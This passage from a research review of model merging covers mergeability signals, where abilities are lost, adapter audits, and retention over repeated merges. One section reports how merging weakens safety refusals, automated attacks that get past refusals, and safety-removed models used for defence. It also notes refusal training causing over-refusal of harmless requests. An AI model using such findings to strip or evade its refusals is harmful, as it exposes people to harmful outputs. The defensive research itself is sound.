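The two studies also measured different outcomes. Cao and colleagues merged finished experts all at once and compared the merged model with each expert. Wang and colleagues followed models through a sequence of updates and compared each task's score with its earlier best, and three of their four strategies involved no merging. The studies mostly agree where they are most similar. Geometry conflict between pairs of tasks was almost unrelated to the immediate damage, and the mismatch with the model state did not track forgetting under AimMerging.

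*Demystifying Mergeability*, by Zhou and colleagues, compares both kinds of signal on the same merges, although it covers only pairs of image classifiers. Hidden-state measures were the best single predictors for three of the five merging methods.

| Measure | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TSV | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states: dot product | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
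| Task vectors: cosine | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Overlap of strongest input directions | −0.05 | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Overlap of weakest input directions | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.28 | −0.01 |
| Gradients: distance | −0.26 | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 | −0.25 |

*Correlation of single measures with accuracy after merging, over 190 pairs of image classifiers, from Zhou and colleagues. The gradients are those with respect to the model's weights.*

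The weak result for cosine agrees with what Cao and colleagues found in language models. But hidden states were useless for TIES and almost useless for task arithmetic, where overlap between the weakest directions worked best. For two models, averaging and task arithmetic differ only in the scale λ, so changing that one coefficient can apparently make a signal stop working.

The ranking changed again in the combined predictor, which relied most on gradients. Removing the subspace measures lowered its correlation by 0.045 and 0.014 on the two models, while removing the simpler comparisons of task vectors lowered it by about 0.01. Hidden states predicted well on their own but added little to the combined predictor, perhaps because other measures contain much of the same information.

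Song and Zheng advise developers to check the compatibility of hidden states first, treat sign conflicts and subspace overlap as secondary signs, and choose measures that suit the merging method. Choosing measures to suit the method is well supported, but checking hidden states first has weaker support because it relies heavily on the experiments by Cao and colleagues.

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice between weights and hidden states. Wu trained a large Qwen model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and compared three places to store what it learned: a single LoRA adapter trained throughout, a fresh adapter merged into the model after each task, and a memory table indexed by short token sequences.

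| Where the model stored new learning | Change on general mathematics text | Change on learned tasks' own inputs | Rise in loss on learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory table | 26 | 39 | 0.31 |
| Merged adapters | 64 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Single adapter | 97 | 38 | 0.30 |

*Change in the final hidden states in per cent, and average rise in loss, from Wu.*

The memory table looks safest when judged by hidden states on general text, but the merged adapters forgot least. Across tasks and storage methods, forgetting correlated at 0.85 with the change in hidden states on the learned tasks' own inputs, and a separate experiment on Llama 3 8B gave 0.71. Part of this correlation is built in, because Wu kept the output layer fixed, so the final hidden states completely determined the predictions. The measurement also comes after the update, too late to serve as a warning. Still, the results suggest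 that hidden states are most informative on inputs from the old tasks, which a developer without old data lacks.

A fair test of the two approaches would calculate every signal on the same language-model experts before merging them. The signals should include hidden-state distance, geometry conflict, the cosine between task vectors, and the disturbance xᵀCx measured on a few inputs from each old task. The test would then merge the experts all at once and one at a time, using several methods and tuning the scale for each. It should compare every signal with the same outcome, scored so that a change in answer format does not count as lost knowledge.

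Zhou and colleagues' design, with 20 tasks and predictions for pairs that include an unseen task, would be a good starting point. Each signal should improve on predictions made from the base model's accuracy, the size of the updates and the number of tasks so far. The experimenters should also compute hidden-state distance separately on old-task inputs, new-task inputs and general text. If hidden-state distance beats the weight-based signals only on old-task inputs, developers without those inputs would do just as well using the weight-based signals.

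## Which earlier abilities are lost, and at what stage

The remedy for a merged model that has lost an ability depends on when the loss happened. If fine-tuning damaged an expert, a better merging method may only carry the damage into the merged model. If every source model still has the ability, the merge caused the loss. An ability can also survive one merge and gradually weaken over later ones.

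Testing the base model, the expert and the merged model on the same task separates most of these cases.

| Base | Expert | Merged model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | Fine-tuning removed the ability |
| High | Low | High | Fine-tuning removed it and the merge restored it |
| High | High | Low | The merge removed it |
| Low | High | Low | The merged model never acquired it |

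Merging several experts requires running this test on each of them, and a series of merges requires running it again after every merge.

*BACAM* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that allow the full comparison. Its four experts are agents, models that complete a task over many turns of acting and reading the result. All of them started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One specialises in online shopping, one in calling software tools, one in answering questions with a search engine, and one in household tasks in a text simulation.

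| Model | Shopping | Tools | Search | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.0 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 20.7 |
| Shopping expert | 78.0 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 24.3 |
| Tool expert | 0.0 | 30.0 | 12.7 | 10.7 |
| Search expert | 0.8 | 11.0 | 24.3 | 9.3 |
| Household expert | 1.8 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 98.6 |
| Averaging | 4.8 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 35.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 66.4 |
| WUDI | 38.2 | 0.0 | 25.1 | 72.1 |
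| BACAM | 77.2 | 38.0 | 23.8 | 88.6 |

*Success rate in per cent, from Li and colleagues. The household column covers the kinds of room seen in training.*

Tuning for tools or search halved the base model's success at household tasks before any merge. Tool use was lost in the merge itself. Every source model completed at least 4 of the 100 tool tasks, but Li and colleagues tried fifteen existing merging methods and none produced a model that completed more than 2. Shopping scores were low because the merges took in only part of the expert's skill. This is not forgetting, since the base model could not do the task at all.

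### Why a better expert can merge worse

Fine-tuning can also produce an expert that performs well alone but loses ability when merged. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5-base on seven language tasks for up to 2,048 steps and merged the seven experts at each training length. They also tried ending training on each task once accuracy on held-out examples stopped improving (early stopping).

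| Training | Separate experts | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 steps | 78.2 | 73.7 | 75.7 |
| 2,048 steps | 82.0 | 70.1 | 72.2 |
| Early stopping, 485 steps on average | 82.3 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| Early stopping, 269 steps on average | 81.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |

*Average accuracy in per cent, from Horoi and colleagues.*

Between 256 and 2,048 training steps, the experts gained 3.8 points but their task-arithmetic merge lost 3.6, so its merging loss rose from 5.8 to 14.5 per cent. Experts stopped early were about as good as the longest-trained ones and merged better than any others. Most of the damage to the merge came from continuing to train an expert after it had stopped improving.

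The effect was larger with LoRA. On eight image tasks, TIES scored 66.9 per cent when it merged experts trained for 128 steps, but 50.7 per cent when it merged experts trained for 2,048, although the experts themselves improved by about a point.

Horoi and colleagues trace this to memorisation. In their image experiments, the models learned typical examples early, and after the first 100 steps the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the remaining loss. They measured memorisation by comparing a model's confidence on an example with and without that example in the training set. The difference grew from 0.21 at step 256 to 0.45 at step 2,048 for the hardest examples, and never exceeded 0.01 for the easiest.

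Suppose a short training run changes two of expert A's weights by (0.40, 0), and a longer run changes them by (0.40, 0.30). The change to the second weight lets A memorise a few odd examples, but only if it is at least 0.25. Expert B relies on that weight staying unchanged. Merging the longer-trained A with B by task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 reduces the change to 0.15, which is too small to help with A's odd examples and may still disturb B.

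The hardest 30 per cent of examples made up just over half of the examples that the experts got right and the merged model got wrong. The merged model lost these hard examples at a little more than twice the rate of the others, so memorisation explains a good part of the loss but not all of it. Removing the hardest examples from training made the merges worse, which suggests that some memorisation is useful.

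Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, found partly the opposite with newer language models. They trained LoRA experts on Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, for between a quarter and five times as long as it took to reach the lowest held-out loss. When they merged the 4B experts by averaging, the mathematics score fell from 64.8 per cent with the least-trained experts to 20.3 per cent with the most-trained. With TIES, the score rose from 60.3 per cent to a peak of 66.7 per cent, reached when the experts had trained for three times as long as the lowest loss required.

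In the T5 experiments, TIES was among the methods most harmed by long training, while averaging fully fine-tuned experts was not harmed. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that their larger models and higher LoRA rank explain the difference. Horoi and colleagues found that a higher rank reduced the damage, but no experiment has varied all these conditions together.

Kozodoi and colleagues advise developers who use TIES or DARE to train experts well past the usual stopping point, but their own scores give this advice limited support. On the 4B model, TIES averaged 59.8 and task arithmetic 62.3, each at its best training lengths. Those lengths were chosen separately for mathematics, code, instruction-following and multilingual questions, so neither average belongs to a single model. It is safer to save several checkpoints of each expert and choose among them by testing the merged model. For this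 reason, Horoi and colleagues ask developers to publish at least one intermediate checkpoint.

### Auditing adapters before a merge

Someone who downloads experts cannot control their training but can inspect them. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, propose two checks for public LoRA adapters. The base model named in the adapter's configuration file must match the intended one exactly, and the total size of the update must exceed 1.0. They compute this size as

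√(Σ ‖sBA‖²),

where the sum runs over all layers and s is the adapter's scaling constant.

Only 6 of 80 adapters found by searching a public hub passed both checks. The most common problem was a mismatched base model, which affected 41 of the 62 adapters that loaded. Many of those 41 would work well on the base model they name, so the figure measures how easily a search turns up the wrong adapter, not how many adapters are broken.

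One bad adapter can greatly reduce a merged model's accuracy. Merging four audited adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by simple addition gave a score of 61.5 per cent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Adding a fifth adapter whose update was almost zero changed the score to 61.2 per cent, while adding one made for Llama 3 instead lowered it to 38.1 per cent. Aharon and colleagues blame the mismatched base model. However, that adapter's update was also nearly three times as large as any of the others, and they did not test it on Llama 3, so the size of the update or the adapter's training may be the real cause. A quick comparison of outputs on ten short prompts did not detect the problem.

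After the audit, Aharon and colleagues tested each adapter alone, which helps show whether abilities were lost before or during merging. The base model scored 70.7 on GSM8K. On their own, the code, mathematics and general-language adapters lowered this score by 2.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points, and the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly the 10.5 that the four-way merge lost in the main experiment. The individual adapters therefore account for almost all of the loss on this test, leaving little to attribute to interference between them. On HumanEval, a programming test, the merge lost 18.3 points and the code adapter alone lost only 3.0. The stage at which that larger loss occurred is unknown, because Aharon and colleagues did not test the other three adapters on HumanEval.

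Halving the updates with task arithmetic brought GSM8K back to 70.5 and HumanEval to 56.1, against 62.8 for the base. Halving them lost little because the adapters had added little. The mathematics adapter's gain on a harder mathematics test was one point, less than the standard error. A search over coefficients gave that adapter a negative coefficient, though the resulting model scored 67.2 on the full GSM8K test, below task arithmetic. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, likewise found that task arithmetic was the only method that reliably improved on the base when merging mixed checkpoints.

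### Refusal of harmful requests

Safety training also counts as an earlier ability, but tests of mathematics or code do not cover it. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a harmless mathematics skill to several chat models. They then measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request, counting an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed.

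On a fixed set of 400 requests, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 17 per cent. Merging in the mathematics skill did not raise either rate. It appeared to lower both, but most of the drop came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. Mistral-7B started at 48 per cent, and its merges ranged from 51 to 65 per cent, whether the added skill was mathematics or came from a model tuned not to refuse. Merging can therefore weaken refusal even when the added skill is harmless, but in these tests that happened only in Mistral-7B, where refusal was already weak.

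Each of these merges added one skill to the base model. At full scale, merging a single skill by task arithmetic reproduces the fine-tuned expert, so at least part of Mistral's loss probably came from fine-tuning.

Tests that use fixed requests can also miss a weakness. On a sample of 50 requests, an automated attack that searches for wording to get past a refusal succeeded on 28 to 38 per cent for the Qwen mathematics merges and at most 12 per cent for the Llama ones. Against the unmerged Qwen model it succeeded on 48 per cent, so the weakness was there before merging.

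Merging several experts can also weaken refusal through dilution. Kozodoi and colleagues included a safety expert among their five. On the 4B model, at the usual training length, the merged model refused 25.5 per cent of harmful requests with averaging, 42.0 with task arithmetic and 53.5 with TIES. They don't report refusal rates for the base model or the safety expert, so the size of the loss is unclear. Longer training raised the TIES figure to 68.5 per cent on the 4B model. On the 2B model, training three times as long as usual cut it from 36.0 to 16.5 per cent, although that length was the best for the model's mathematics, code and instruction-following.

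Two experts trained for safety can still conflict. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tuned one copy of Gemma 3 1B to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale, and another to refuse harmful requests.

| Model | Grades harm correctly | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
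| Grading expert | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal expert | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

*Scores in per cent, from Choudhary and colleagues.*

Merging preserved refusal but not grading. Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the difference in update size, because the two task vectors hardly overlap (their cosine is 0.011) and the refusal expert's update was four to five times as large as the grading expert's in each layer. When they retrained the refusal expert on as few examples as the grading expert, grading still scored only 10.5 with averaging and 0.4 with TIES, so size is probably not the whole explanation. The last column shows that refusal training also made the model turn down more harmless requests, and that averaging partly reversed this.

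Merging a chat model back towards its pre-trained base, a common remedy for forgetting, can weaken the effects of safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B. As the base model's share of the merge grew, scores for avoiding toxic text fell towards the base model's level. A merge can do worse than all of its sources, as the tool-use scores show, so the paper's argument that such a merge must be at least as safe as its base does not hold.

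Ma and colleagues also outline a defence, SubSafe-Merge, for updates that remove refusal. It compares the base model with a copy whose refusal someone has deliberately removed. The strongest directions of that difference, the columns of U, form a safety subspace in each layer, and the method deletes the part of a new update that lies in it:

τ_safe = τ − UUᵀτ.

If the safety direction is (1, 0), an update of (0.3, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.5). Removing the component along the safety direction needs no data, and Ma and colleagues report that it prevents the loss of refusal while keeping the new skill. It does not help when a harmless update weakens refusal through other directions, as may have happened with Mistral, or when the base model was already fragile. Other defences merge only selected layers, mask weights that matter for safety, or train on synthetic safety data. Most evaluations of these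 other defences used fixed requests, so their resistance to attack remains largely untested.

### Retention over repeated merges

Adding adapters one at a time can gradually weaken an earlier ability, but it does not always do so. Aharon and colleagues measured GSM8K performance after each of four additions. With plain addition, the scores were 68.5, 65.1, 62.9 and 61.5. With task arithmetic at half scale, they were 68.3, 70.7, 68.8 and 70.1. The steady decline under plain addition therefore came largely from the scale of the updates.

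BACAM, the method Li and colleagues propose, handles a series of merges by learning how far to move each weight towards the new expert:

θ_merged = θ_old + g(θ_new − θ_old).

Every weight has its own gate between 0 and 1. If a weight is 0.20 in the old model and 0.60 in the new expert, a gate of 0.25 gives a merged weight of 0.30.

1. Start with every gate at 0, and let the candidate model attempt both the new task and the earlier ones.
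2. On the new task, adjust the gates so that the candidate's choice of each token moves closer to the new expert's.
3. On every earlier task, limit how far its choices may drift from those of the old merged model.
4. Where the two goals pull a weight matrix in opposite directions, shrink the steps that matrix takes towards the new expert.
5. Repeat with fresh attempts, then fold the gates into the weights.

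The candidate has to make its own attempts because changing one action changes everything the agent sees afterwards. BACAM deletes old experts but keeps unlabelled examples and working environments for every earlier task, so it is not data-free and is closer to replay than to the methods it beats, most of which use no examples. It averaged 62.8 per cent with 20 attempts per task in each round and 44.0 per cent with one, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best alternative.

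| Order of merging | Shopping | Tools | Search | Household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, tools, search, household | 78.0 → 77.2 | 32.0 → 38.0 | 24.1 → 23.8 | 88.6 |
| Household, search, tools, shopping | 63.0 | 31.0 → 27.0 | 24.1 → 24.1 | 98.6 → 96.4 |
| Tools, shopping, household, search | 67.8 → 56.8 | 30.0 → 38.0 | 25.4 | 88.6 → 84.3 |
| Search, household, shopping, tools | 65.6 → 58.2 | 33.0 | 24.3 → 25.4 | 90.0 → 82.9 |

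*BACAM's success rate in per cent when each task joined → at the end of the sequence, from Li and colleagues.*

Li and colleagues conclude that merging order mainly affects how well the model acquires new tasks, not how well it keeps old ones. The merged model scored 9 to 15 points below the experts on shopping and household tasks whenever these were added later in the sequence, but it matched the experts on tool use and search. Starting with shopping or household tasks, the two harder ones, avoids the shortfall on whichever comes first, because the first merged model is the expert itself.

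The evidence on retention is weaker because the reported forgetting figures cover only the first task in each sequence. That task never lost more than 2.1 points. In the third sequence, shopping was the second task added. It fell 10.2 points short of its expert and then lost another 11.0. In the fourth sequence, it fell 12.4 points short and later lost 7.4. Forgetting therefore lowered shopping scores nearly as much as incomplete learning did. Adding a fifth task, airline customer service, lowered the household-task score of a version of BACAM with fewer attempts by another 7.1 points.

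Merging with an older copy of the model may help in a long series. In a six-generation experiment in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, merging a model with its own ancestor beat merging it with a contemporary in every run.

### Facts, skills and answer formats

Abilities that require an exact answer format often look worst after a merge. The merged Gemma models scored 13 per cent or less when grading requests on four levels of harm. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so the models must often have given no valid grade. They may have refused instead, and could still have recognised which requests were harmful. RECALL's results on film reviews suggested a similar format problem.

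The agents' scores fit this pattern. Most merges kept the ability to search, where an answer counts if the right phrase appears anywhere in it. The merges failed almost completely on tool tasks, which count only if every turn passes an automatic check. Strict scoring over many steps magnifies small losses. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes ten steps without error about 60 per cent of the time, and at 85 per cent per step this falls to about 20 per cent. On shopping tasks, the TSV merge kept 74 per cent of the expert's score when Li and colleagues gave partial credit, compared with 51 per cent under all-or-nothing scoring.

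Giving a model several tries at the same problem can help distinguish an unreliable skill from a missing one. With ten tries at each programming problem, Aharon and colleagues' half-scale merge solved 74.4 per cent and the base model solved 73.2 per cent, although the merge did slightly worse than the base model with one try. Simply adding the adapters together solved only 60.4 per cent with ten tries, which suggests a more serious loss.

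There is less evidence about whether merging loses facts. When chat models were merged with their base models, scores on questions about hazardous knowledge hardly changed, while behaviour on toxic text did. But both source models probably knew the same facts, so the merge didn't put them at risk. Newly memorised exceptions seem easier to lose, at least in the image models that Horoi and colleagues studied. None of these studies compares facts, skills and answer formats in a single merge, which would be the fairest test.

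### Losses that nobody tests for

Cai and colleagues warn that average scores can hide damage to individual abilities. In the agent experiments, WUDI had the best average score of the existing methods but completed none of the tool tasks.

Merging is more likely to lose an ability when the score that guides the merge doesn't measure it. Kozodoi and colleagues tested Greedy Soup, which adds an expert only if doing so improves the merged model's score on held-out examples. That score covered accuracy but not refusal, so the procedure could reject the safety expert without anyone noticing. On the 4B model, at the usual training length, Greedy Soup averaged 56.3 per cent on the accuracy tests and TIES averaged 51.1 per cent, so a developer who looked only at those averages would have chosen Greedy Soup. However, Greedy Soup refused 23.0 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 53.5 per cent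 for TIES.
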